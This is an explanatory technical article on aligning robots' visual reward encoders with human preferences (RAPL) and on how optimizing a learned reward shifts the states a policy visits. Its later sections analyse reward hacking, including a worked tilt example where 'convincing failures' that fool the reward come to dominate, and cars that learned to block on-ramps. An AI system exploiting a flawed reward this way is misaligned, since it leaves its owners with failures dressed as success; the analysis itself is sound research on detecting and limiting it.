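# Why aligning a robot's visual representation on training data does not prevent policy-induced distribution shift

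## How a robot's reward is built from human-aligned visual features

In robotics, representation alignment means tuning the network that processes a robot's camera images so that it places two situations close together when a person would call them similar. Many robots learn from images, which contain many irrelevant details, such as the grain of the table and the shadow of the arm. A robot that scores its own behaviour from images therefore needs a shorter description that keeps what matters to its owner. The tuning uses demonstrations and video rankings from people, which engineers usually collect before the robot starts to practise. Practice then changes what the robot does, and so changes the situations its camera records. This change is called policy-induced distribution shift. It comes from training the robot and would occur even if nothing else in the room changed. A network can therefore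 match human judgement closely on the collected data while the score built on it is wrong in the situations that practice leads to.

### A pushing task with a forbidden zone

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a simplified version of clearing a kitchen counter. A small robot on a flat surface, seen from above, has to push objects into a goal region, which stands for the trash can. Its owner wants the robot and the objects to stay out of a marked zone along the way, which could be the area around an expensive espresso machine. The simulation runs in X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional physics world that *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) introduced for comparing robots with differently shaped bodies.

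The state of this little world is a list of seven numbers: where the robot is and which way it faces, where the object is, and how far the object is from the goal and from the zone. A policy is a rule that picks the robot's next action from what the robot observes. A reward is a number attached to each moment, higher when things go better. Since Tian and colleagues play the owner themselves, they can write down what the owner wants, the true reward, as a formula:

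$$r^*(s) = -d_{\text{goal}} - 2\cdot\mathbb{1}[d_{\text{zone}} < d_{\text{safe}}]$$

The first term rises toward zero as the object nears the goal. The second takes off two points whenever the object comes within a safety margin of the zone. Half a unit from the goal, then, the score is −0.5 in the open and −2.5 inside the margin. (Even this hand-written formula is a little off from the owner's wish as stated, because it has a penalty for the object near the zone and none for the robot's own body.)

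Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The robot acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that runs with high total reward become more likely. This requires a reward for the robot's behavior, but the robot's owner has no formula for calculating it.

An owner can look at two attempts and say which was better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such answers into a reward. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked them to choose the better one; each such question is a preference query. They trained a neural network on the answers to give higher scores to the clips people chose, and trained policies for Atari games and simulated robots to maximise the network's output. That output is a learned reward, which the robot computes in place of the true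 one. The experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Tian and colleagues compare their method mainly against one based on the same idea, which they label "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They collected all their rankings before training the policy, whereas the raters in 2017 kept judging fresh clips while the policy trained.

With a camera in place of the seven numbers, the reward has to start from pixels. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a short vector, the embedding, and the reward depends on the image only through that vector. Write $\phi$ for the encoder and $o^t$ for the image at step $t$. The policy then has to maximise

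$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(\phi(o^t))\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Whatever the encoder drops from the image has no effect on the reward.

Zakka and colleagues trained their encoder without any human judgement. They matched a frame from one demonstration video to its closest frame in a second video, matched that frame back to the first video, and adjusted the encoder until this led back to the original frame. Embeddings trained this way track how far along the task is. The reward was the negative squared distance between the current embedding and the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames. This works well for plain sweeping but fails when the owner cares about the route as well as the destination. Tian and colleagues found that a reward of this type gave high scores to videos in which the robot made progress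 toward the goal while violating the owner's preference.

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) calls this sort of failure representation misalignment. The paper recommends explicitly aligning the robot's representation with people's, in addition to teaching the robot its task, because people ultimately evaluate its performance.

### From ranked videos to an encoder

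Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), a method from Tian and colleagues, uses a small number of human answers to train only the encoder, and scores the encoder's output with a predefined formula. A network that goes straight from images to scores has to learn both what to look at and how to score it from the same few answers.

Tuning an encoder to match a person's visual representation first requires a way to compare the two. A person's embedding can't be read directly, but a person can say whether video A is more like video B or video C. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, define alignment through such triplets. Given a set of $n$ items, the model and the person each judge, for every anchor item and every pair of other items, which of the pair is closer to the anchor. This gives $n(n-1)(n-2)/2$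 questions, and alignment is the share of them on which the two agree. An encoder's degree of alignment is therefore always relative to a particular set of items. Psychologists have long used a related task, in which a person picks the odd one out of three pictures, and Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used such choices to bring general-purpose vision models closer to human similarity judgements.

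Tian and colleagues carry the definition over to videos and enlarge the set. Let $\Xi$ be all possible videos of the task, and let $d$ measure the distance between two videos after the encoder has processed their frames. The representation space of an encoder is then the set of triplets

$$S_\phi = \{(o_i, o_j, o_k) : d(\phi(o_i),\phi(o_j)) < d(\phi(o_i),\phi(o_k)),\ \ o_i, o_j, o_k \in \Xi\}.$$

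Let $\phi_H$ be the human's encoder and $\phi_R$ the robot's. The alignment problem is to choose $\phi_R$ so that $S_{\phi_R}$ differs as little as possible from $S_{\phi_H}$. This definition is strong because it covers every video the robot could produce, including videos of behavior nobody anticipated.

The alignment problem cannot be solved exactly, as Tian and colleagues point out, because nobody has the human's encoder as a function and the set of triplets is infinite. They instead use a finite subset of triplets that a person has ranked. A pool of 100 videos yields 485,100 distinct triplets, while RAPL's main experiments use 150 triplets. Beyond those 150, RAPL's estimate of the person's preferences depends on how the encoder generalizes.

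There is some reason to hope it generalizes well. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The models that agreed more with people also performed better on pictures chosen to fool classifiers and on drawings or sculptures of familiar objects, even after correcting for each model's performance on ordinary classification. However, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested every model on the same pictures and did not search for pictures that a particular model got wrong.

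RAPL infers similarity from the owner's preference rankings. If the owner ranks video $i$ above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, the triplet records that $j$ is closer to $i$ than $k$ is. This is sound when quality varies along a single dimension, because the second-best of three videos is then always nearer to the best than the worst is. Similarity in this sense depends on preference rather than appearance. Two videos that look almost identical should end up far apart if the object clips the forbidden zone in only one of them, and two that look quite different should end up close if they please the owner equally.

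To fit the encoder, Tian and colleagues need the probability of each answer, and they take it from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

$$P(j \text{ closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \frac{e^{-d(\phi(o_i),\phi(o_j))}}{e^{-d(\phi(o_i),\phi(o_j))} + e^{-d(\phi(o_i),\phi(o_k))}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two distances. It is 50% when the distances are equal and about 73% when the gap is one unit. Training adjusts the encoder to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Tian and colleagues start from ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, replace its final classification layer with a 32-output linear layer, and train only that layer. Training on the rankings can therefore reweight and combine the features that ResNet-18 computes, but it cannot recover details that the earlier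 layers discarded.

### From an encoder to a reward

The formulas above still lack the distance $d$ between two videos, which may show the same thing at different speeds. RAPL uses optimal transport, a way of measuring how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Treat each video as $T$ points in the embedding space, one per frame, each carrying a weight of $1/T$. A transport plan $\mu$ is a table whose entry $\mu_{t,t'}$ says how much weight moves from frame $t$ of the first video to frame $t'$ of the second, with every row and every column adding up to $1/T$. Moving weight between two frames costs $c$, for instance the cosine distance between their embeddings. The distance between the videos is the cost of the cheapest plan $\mu^*$:

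$$d(\phi(o_i),\phi(o_j)) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T} c\big(\phi(o_i^t),\phi(o_j^{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

(In the later of their two papers a minus sign stands in front of this sum. Taken literally it would make the most unlike videos the closest, so it is presumably a slip.)

Suppose each of the two videos has two frames, one with the object far from the goal and one with it near. Matching far with far and near with near adds 0.1 to the total per unit of weight, and crossing them adds 0.8. The plan with the smallest total sends half the weight along each matching pair, so the distance is 0.1. Playing the first video backwards would not change the distance, because the calculation ignores frame order. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) cite trouble with temporal consistency as a reason to avoid optimal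 transport on long tasks. Finding the exact optimum for videos of realistic length takes a lot of computation, so Tian and colleagues add a term that favours spread-out plans, weighted by a small constant, and solve the modified problem with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative procedure.

Once the encoder is tuned they freeze it, and the same transport plan supplies the reward. The owner provides demonstrations of the task done properly. After each run, RAPL compares the robot's video with every demonstration, picks the closest, $o_+$, and gives frame $t$ of the robot's video the reward

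$$r(o_R^t) = -\sum_{t'=1}^{T} c\big(\phi(o_R^t),\phi(o_+^{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

The undiscounted sum of these rewards over a run equals the negative of the transport distance between the run and the demonstration. The highest possible total is zero, which a run gets if its frames match the demonstration's exactly in embedding space. The reward for one frame depends on the rest of the run because the transport plan depends on all the run's frames.

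Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022) had already used this formula in *Watch and Match*, on a real robot arm with a single demonstration and an hour of practice per task. They reached an average success rate of 90.1% over 14 tasks, against 36.1% for a policy that only copied the demonstrated actions. RAPL contributes the encoder and removes the need for recorded actions, requiring only ranked videos.

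This reward has no term for the forbidden zone on the counter. The robot loses points for pushing an object through the zone only if the features of those frames are far from the features of the demonstration frames that the plan pairs them with. The robot learns what the owner wants only through the demonstrations and the 32 numbers that represent each image. Zakka and colleagues acknowledged a corresponding assumption in their own system, which also used a frozen encoder. They wrote that their demonstrations contained only successes, so they expected the encoder to generalize to new states that the robot would meet during training.

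### Agreement, correlation and success in simulation

In their simulated experiments, Tian and colleagues replaced human raters with a program, the "simulated human", which drew 150 triplets uniformly at random from a pool of videos and ranked them by the true reward. They had composed the pool so that its rewards were spread roughly evenly from bad to good. This setup is generous because the pool contains plenty of failures for the encoder to learn from, and because building it requires the true reward. They also supplied 10 expert demonstrations for computing the transport reward.

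Each policy network received the true state, the list of positions and distances, instead of camera images. Only the reward used the encoder. Tian and colleagues did this, following Zakka and colleagues, so that any difference between methods would come from the reward. It also removes one way for a robot to fail, since a policy that had to find the object in an image could fail even with a perfect reward.

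Several kinds of evidence could show that the alignment worked, and a good result on one is easily mistaken for a good result on another. The most direct evidence would be how often the tuned encoder orders a triplet as the owner does, preferably on triplets it was not trained on. This agreement defines representation alignment, and the training maximises the probability of the recorded answers, but Tian and colleagues report no agreement rate.

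Tian and colleagues report how well the learned reward follows the true one along a video, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when two scores put the moments of a video in the same order, −1 when they put them in opposite orders, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. They averaged it over 100 videos per task but don't say whether they held those videos out of the tuning. In "Franka grouping", a simulated Franka robot arm has to push two objects to the goal together rather than one at a time. "Franka clutter" adds cubes and distracting colours, and the owner cares only about the rectangular blocks. "Kuka grouping" repeats the first task with a different arm.

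| Reward | Franka grouping | Franka clutter | Kuka grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction ("RLHF") | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Transport, masked-image encoder (MVP) | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The same, fine-tuned on task images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Transport, ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Transport, encoder trained on first-person video (R3M) | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

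The four lower rows use RAPL's reward formula with an encoder that was not tuned on human rankings, and their correlations with the true reward are mostly close to zero. This is strong evidence that the formula needs the tuned encoder to track the true reward. A correlation of 0.6 is still moderate. If the two scores were jointly normal, it would mean that somewhat more than a quarter of all pairs of moments were ranked in the wrong order.

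The third kind of evidence is whether a policy trained on the learned reward does what the owner wanted. Tian and colleagues counted a run as a success if the robot completed the task with a high true reward. Policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 80% of the time in the forbidden-zone task and about 60% in the two-dimensional version of grouping, both comparable to policies trained on the true reward. In the forbidden-zone task they also learned faster, reaching 70% success after 10 epochs of training, while policies trained on the true reward needed 100 epochs. In Franka grouping, RAPL's success rate was about 70%, again close to the true reward's, while policies trained on any of the other learned rewards struggled to exceed 10%. In the cluttered version, RAPL's rate was about 65%.

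These success rates are the best evidence for RAPL, and they are stronger evidence about distribution shift than the correlations. A policy in training reaches states that are not in any fixed batch of videos, and the learned reward was still good enough to guide it. But each rate describes only the policies that one algorithm (soft actor-critic, a common choice for continuous control) found within one training budget. The success rates also could not have been predicted from the correlations. A coefficient near 0.6 went with success close to the true reward's, and 0.38 went with almost none, but nobody could have known in advance how high between those values the correlation had to be for training to succeed.

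RAPL's success rate on the Franka arm fell gradually with fewer preference queries, from about 70% with 150 queries to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Direct reward prediction improved only slightly when Tian and colleagues doubled its data to 300 queries, and they report that RAPL still did 75% better with half as many. To look for the reason, they mapped which image regions contributed most to each network's embedding. The directly trained network drew heavily on the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's encoder drew on the objects and the goal region. They also checked that RAPL's emphasis on preferences had not weakened its ability to measure task progress. With the grouping preference removed, RAPL trained on 150 queries gave about the same final success as an encoder trained with the method of Zakka and colleagues on 500 demonstrations.

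### Moving the reward to another arm

An encoder tuned on videos of one robot might learn little beyond what that robot looks like. To test this, Tian and colleagues tuned the encoder on videos of the Franka arm and, without further tuning, used the resulting reward to train a Kuka arm, which looks different on camera. The rank correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.47, but the Kuka policies succeeded about as often as policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained on the rival rewards had success rates barely above zero.

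The X-MAGICAL experiments tuned RAPL's encoder on a short stick-shaped robot, then used the resulting reward to train a gripper on the forbidden-zone task and a longer stick on the grouping task. Success at grouping rose from about 60% with the short stick to about 80% with the longer one. A short stick has trouble keeping two objects together, so a reward that captures the task should let a longer stick do better. The improvement is evidence against the suspicion that RAPL merely teaches a robot to reproduce the look of the demonstrations.

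The transfer results are encouraging, within limits, for the larger question of distribution shift. The reward stayed useful even though swapping the arm changes every image the encoder receives. However, the tasks and preferences were the same, and the most visible change was to the robot's own body, which the tuned encoder had already learned to give less weight to.

### Real robots and synthetic rankings

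*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests RAPL on a physical Franka arm with a human end-user, which gives stronger evidence about human preferences than simulated owners alone. In each of the three tasks, the robot can technically succeed and still annoy people. It should pick up a cup by the handle without touching the inside, lift a bag of chips by the edge without crushing the contents, and take a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl.

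For each task, they trained an initial diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations that mixed good and bad habits. A diffusion policy is a generative model that produces motions in roughly the way image generators produce pictures. They ran this policy from varied starting positions and asked the end-user for 20 rankings of the resulting videos. They asked for only 20 because 200 rankings for one task take about a day. They tuned the encoder on those 20, then used the RAPL reward to rank more videos in the person's place, producing 200 synthetic rankings.

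At this point the hardware study parts ways with the simulations, because no reinforcement learning followed. Tian and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had developed for language models. It skips the stage in which a policy acts and collects rewards. Given an image $o$ and two candidate motions, a preferred one $a^+$ and a rejected one $a^-$, it adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise

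$$P(a^+ \succ a^-) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+|o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|o)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-|o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|o)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the initial policy, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Put plainly, preferred motions become more likely than they were under the initial policy, and rejected ones less likely. All the candidate motions come from the initial policy.

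The end-user watched each policy in 15 random configurations per task and graded its behaviour as good or bad. The scores are the share of good grades.

| Source of the rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward prediction, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
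| Direct reward prediction, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With 15 runs per cell, a difference of 0.1 is one or two runs, so RAPL's small lead over hand-made rankings on the cup and the chips means little, and its deficit on the fork may mean slightly more. On the cup, the score rose from 0.2 with the initial policy to 0.8, an improvement too large to be chance, and RAPL achieved it with a fifth of the human labels.

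Others have since reduced the human input further. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from 10 labelled pairs of clips and uses optimal transport between the embeddings of a large pre-trained video model to label tens of thousands more. In their work on progress-guided preferences, Luu and colleagues replace human rankings with preferences based on how far a run has progressed through the steps of a demonstration, in order. Both methods use an off-the-shelf encoder without tuning it to a particular owner.

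Direct preference optimization also limits what the hardware results can show about distribution shift. During the update, the policy did not move the arm, collect new images or receive a score for its new behaviour, so it had little chance to encounter errors in the RAPL reward. Rafailov and colleagues listed as an open question how a policy trained this way generalizes out of distribution, compared with one that learns from an explicit reward. The simulated runs are the only ones in either RAPL paper in which a policy learned by trial and error from the aligned reward.

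## How optimizing a reward changes the states a policy visits

In the forbidden-zone task that Tian and colleagues simulated, an unskilled robot mostly leaves the object near its starting point, while a skilled one produces camera images of the far end of the counter. Training on any reward, including the true one, changes the visited states in this way.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits when it runs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it for a state $s$ and an action $a$ as

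$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[s_t=s,\ a_t=a]\Big].$$

The sum counts visits, with later visits counting slightly less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first moment of a run has weight 0.1, the next 0.09, then 0.081 and so on. A policy that always pushes the object through the forbidden zone during the fourth, fifth and sixth moments therefore has about 20% of its occupancy there, compared with none for a policy that always goes around.

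With rewards that depend only on the current state and action, a policy's expected discounted reward (scaled by the same $1-\gamma$) is the average reward under its occupancy measure:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure thus have the same score under every such reward. (RAPL's transport reward is not of this kind, so for that reward one has to work with the distribution over whole runs, as the derivation below does.)

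Small changes in what a policy does at each step can add up to a large change in where it goes. The probability of a whole run, or rollout, $\tau$ is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where the factors written $P$ belong to the environment and the factors written $\pi$ to the policy. Take the ratio of this probability under two policies and the environment's factors cancel, which leaves a product of per-step ratios. If a robot used to steer left half the time and now does so 55% of the time, each left turn is only 1.1 times as likely as before, but a run of fifty left turns in a row is about 117 times as likely. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulator of diabetes patients. A policy that chose insulin doses close to the original policy's, only slightly lower on average, brought the simulated patients to glucose levels far outside the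 healthy range.

### A changed policy in an unchanged world

Policy-induced distribution shift is the change in visited states that comes from the $\pi$ factors alone. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for reward models in general, where the reward determines the new policy, which in turn determines the data on which the reward must be correct.

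Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, use "distributional shift" to mean nearly the opposite. They reserve it for changes in one of five parts of the interaction. On the kitchen counter, these would be a different starting position for the object, a new camera lens, a policy network compressed to run on cheaper hardware, a slipperier surface, or an owner who now wants something different done with the espresso machine. They explicitly exclude differences in the data that arise only because learning has updated the policy. They still accept that learning changes the visited states, so the disagreement is about terminology.

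The transfer from the Franka arm to the Kuka arm falls mostly on Wibowo and colleagues' side of this distinction. But the Kuka policy then trained on the reward, which added a policy-induced shift, so the success rate reflects both. *GIFT* (2026) warns more generally that a learned robot reward may give arbitrary or misleading values to states missing from its training set. This risk is the same whether the states are new because someone rearranged the kitchen or because the robot learned to reach them.

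An engineer can keep a camera fixed in place but can't keep a policy fixed while training it. The changes also differ in how they relate to the reward. A new lamp in the kitchen alters the images in a way unrelated to the reward, whereas training moves the policy toward whatever earns a high reward.

### Three distributions to keep apart

It is easy to confuse the situations in the alignment data with those in the initial policy's rollouts and those in the trained policy's rollouts. These three sets relate to each other quite differently in the two RAPL set-ups.

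| | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment data | Triplets from a pool of videos with evenly spread true reward, plus 10 expert demonstrations | 20 human rankings of the initial policy's rollouts |
| Initial policy | The starting point of soft actor-critic, normally an untrained network | A diffusion policy trained on 100 mixed demonstrations |
| Trained policy | The result of trial and error on RAPL's reward | The result of direct preference optimization on 200 synthetic rankings |

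On the real arm, Tian and colleagues drew the alignment data from the initial policy, so it is a small sample of that policy's behavior. In simulation, the alignment data came instead from a pool split evenly between good and bad videos, which is nothing like what an untrained robot produces.

Any measure of how well a reward or an encoder agrees with a person is an average over a particular distribution of states. For example, RAPL's rank correlation with the true reward applies to the videos used to compute it and to others drawn in the same way. The alignment data can't include the trained policy's rollouts, because engineers collect that data before they train the policy.

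### The exponential tilt

How far the third distribution moves from the second depends on the training method. One widely used objective has an exact solution. It rewards the policy for a high score and penalises it for straying from the initial policy:

$$\max_{p}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}[r(\tau)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}.$$

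Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the initial policy's distribution over rollouts, $p$ is the distribution to be chosen, and $r(\tau)$ is the learned reward of a whole rollout. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\lambda$ is the inverse temperature. A larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty and harder optimization. (Papers differ on whether the more usual letter, $\beta$, stands for the temperature or its inverse.)

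Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the solution from nothing more than the fact that KL is never negative. In the notation used here, the argument starts from a guess at the answer:

$$p_\lambda(\tau) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\lambda r(\tau)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_\tau p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\lambda r(\tau)}.$$

This is the exponential tilt: multiply the initial probability of each rollout by the exponential of its reward, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. For any other distribution $p$, writing out the divergence from $p$ to this guess gives

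$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_p[r] + \log Z_\lambda.$$

Divide by $\lambda$ and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z_\lambda - \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\lambda).$$

The left side is the objective. On the right, the first term is the same for every $p$, and the second subtracts a quantity that is positive unless $p = p_\lambda$, where it is zero. So the tilt is the unique optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1.

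Dymetman traces the result to control theory in the 2000s, before its use in language models, and says that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it. Direct preference optimization, which Tian and colleagues used on the real arm, is built on this result. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) note in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that direct preference optimization has the same ideal solution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, provided that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. On the arm, the method tilts the probabilities of candidate motions given an image.

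Adding a constant to every reward does not change the formula's result, because the constant cancels in the division. Only differences between rewards matter. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so the value of this inverse temperature means little without knowing the scale of the reward.

The derivation lets $p$ be any distribution over rollouts, but a robot controls only the $\pi$ factors. If the object starts in a random place and some places make success easier, the ideal tilt would include more of the easy starts, which no policy can arrange. A policy can therefore achieve the exact tilt when the start is fixed and the environment is deterministic, but otherwise the tilt is an approximation.

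### A worked example

Suppose the initial policy in the forbidden-zone task produces three kinds of rollout. In 10% the robot delivers the object and keeps clear of the zone, and the learned reward is 0.8. In 1% it delivers the object but clips the zone in a way that the reward misses, and the learned reward is 1.0. In the remaining 89% the object hardly moves, and the reward is 0.2. (These numbers are invented, and the reward is shifted to be positive, which the tilt ignores.)

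At inverse temperature 5, the three shares before normalising are $0.10\,e^{4}\approx 5.46$, $0.01\,e^{5}\approx 1.48$ and $0.89\,e^{1}\approx 2.42$. They add up to 9.36, and dividing by that total gives 58%, 16% and 26%. The same calculation at other settings gives:

| Inverse temperature | Successes | Convincing failures | Plain failures | Mean learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.27 |
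| 2 | 26% | 4% | 70% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 58% | 16% | 26% | 0.68 |
| 7 | 65% | 26% | 9% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 57% | 42% | 1% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 15% | 85% | 0% | 0.97 |

The learned reward rises throughout the table, while true success rises from 10% to about 65% and then falls to 15%. The result at 5 looks good, but the policy there clips the zone sixteen times as often as before.

The derivative of the logarithm of an outcome's share with respect to $\lambda$ is that outcome's reward minus the current average reward, so an outcome gains share exactly while its reward is above average. Successes have a reward of 0.8, so their share grows until the average reward reaches 0.8, near $\lambda=7$, and shrinks after that.

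*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to robots that carry out the right action on the wrong object, such as opening the wrong drawer. It distinguishes two regimes, which correspond to the upper and lower parts of the table. While low-scoring failures make up most rollouts, optimization makes them rarer and makes both successes and convincing failures more common. Under stronger optimization, the highest-scoring outcomes come to dominate, and if those are failures, the success rate falls.

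The first regime doesn't require the reward to rank failures above successes. If the convincing failures' reward is lowered from 1.0 to 0.75, every success outscores them. Hard optimization then eventually eliminates these failures, but their share first rises from 1% to almost 6% because 0.75 is still far above the initial average reward.

Repeated training rounds can move a policy down the table even if no one chooses a large $\lambda$. Some methods replace the reference with the latest policy after each round, then penalise distance from that new reference. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that if each round reaches its exact optimum with the same reward, the tilts multiply and the inverse temperatures add. Two rounds at $\lambda = 5$ are therefore equivalent to one at $\lambda = 10$, and four rounds to one at $\lambda = 20$. Real training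 departs from this arithmetic, sometimes helpfully. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found the predicted equivalence for the learned reward, but resetting the reference produced significantly higher true reward than weakening the penalty.

### Reweighting old outcomes and reaching new ones

Everything in the worked example already happened under the initial policy, some of it as rarely as once in a hundred runs. In general, the exact tilt cannot produce new rollouts, because a rollout with initial probability zero still has probability zero after multiplication by $e^{\lambda r}$, however high its reward. At $\lambda=0$ the tilt is the initial policy. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, it becomes reward maximization within the initial policy's support, according to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026). *Revisiting scaling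 laws for reward optimization* (2026) computes an approximate tilt for a language model without any training, by reweighting 8,192 responses from the initial model for each prompt.

Staying inside the initial policy's support is a much weaker condition than staying near the alignment data. Twenty rankings of three videos each cover at most 60 videos. If 1% of rollouts are convincing failures, there is about a 55% chance that 60 independent rollouts include none. In that case, the person ranking them would never see the behaviour that makes up 16% of rollouts at $\lambda=5$.

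Rarity protects less than one might hope. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a toy model with one good output and a group of bad ones, which the initial model produces with total probability $\epsilon$ and which the reward overrates by a margin $\gamma$ (here a reward gap rather than the discount). In that model the bad outputs reach half of the tilted distribution when

$$\lambda\gamma = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

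The right side is about 4.6 for outputs that occur once in a hundred times and about 13.8 for outputs that occur once in a million, so making the bad outputs ten thousand times rarer only triples the optimization needed to make them prominent. A pool of 8,192 samples would miss a one-in-a-million outcome about 99% of the time, so a tilt computed on that pool could look harmless even when the exact tilt is harmful.

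For robots, the support often includes nearly anything the robot can physically do. The usual soft actor-critic policy picks each action from a bell curve squeezed into the motors' range, which gives some probability to every action the motors can carry out. Saying that such a policy "never leaves the support" therefore rules out very little. Soft actor-critic also adds a bonus for randomness instead of a KL penalty toward a policy trained on demonstrations. Dymetman's note shows that such a bonus amounts to a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution. In the RAPL simulations, only the reward pulled the policy toward the demonstrations.

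Training a neural network also changes behaviour in ways that no reweighting describes. The network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update that makes one motion more likely also changes the motions it produces elsewhere, including in states where it has never received a reward. The updated policy then collects new rollouts and learns from those. Luo and colleagues used two training set-ups that show the difference. In one, they froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences to start it from. On their drawer task, the tilt gives the selector's ideal solution exactly, apart from estimation error, because the selector can only change how often it chooses each of 24 existing behaviours. In the other, they updated all 251.7 million parameters of the network that generates the motions. They call the tilt a first-order description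 of this second case, since fine-tuning also creates new behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator to maximise average speed, which is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. The cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so recordings of ordinary driving would have contained almost no examples of this behaviour. It could be called an extremely rare outcome that training made more common or a new one that training produced, but the distinction matters little in practice because any data set of realistic size would lack it either way.

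### Shift that the owner wants

Training can raise a policy's success rate only by changing its distribution over rollouts, since the same distribution would give the same success rate. RAPL's large improvement on the cup task therefore required the robot to stop doing much of what it did before. This shift is harmless when the reward is accurate. In the worked example, if successes get a reward of 1 and both kinds of failure get 0, the tilt reaches 90% success at an inverse temperature of about 4.4 and keeps improving at higher values. Luo and colleagues ran the corresponding control on their drawer task, where training on the simulator's completion signal raised success by about 14 points and left wrong-object failures nearly unchanged.

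One can put a minimum price on the improvement. Raising success from 10% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76,$$

whatever the reward and the algorithm. The flawed reward's tilt at $\lambda=5$ is at a divergence of about 1.15, less than that minimum, and it already contains the 16% of convincing failures. So a KL limit loose enough to allow 90% success also allows a good deal of harm. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved and has no term for whether the move was a good one. (Laidlaw and colleagues propose limiting a different divergence, chi-squared, between occupancy measures.)

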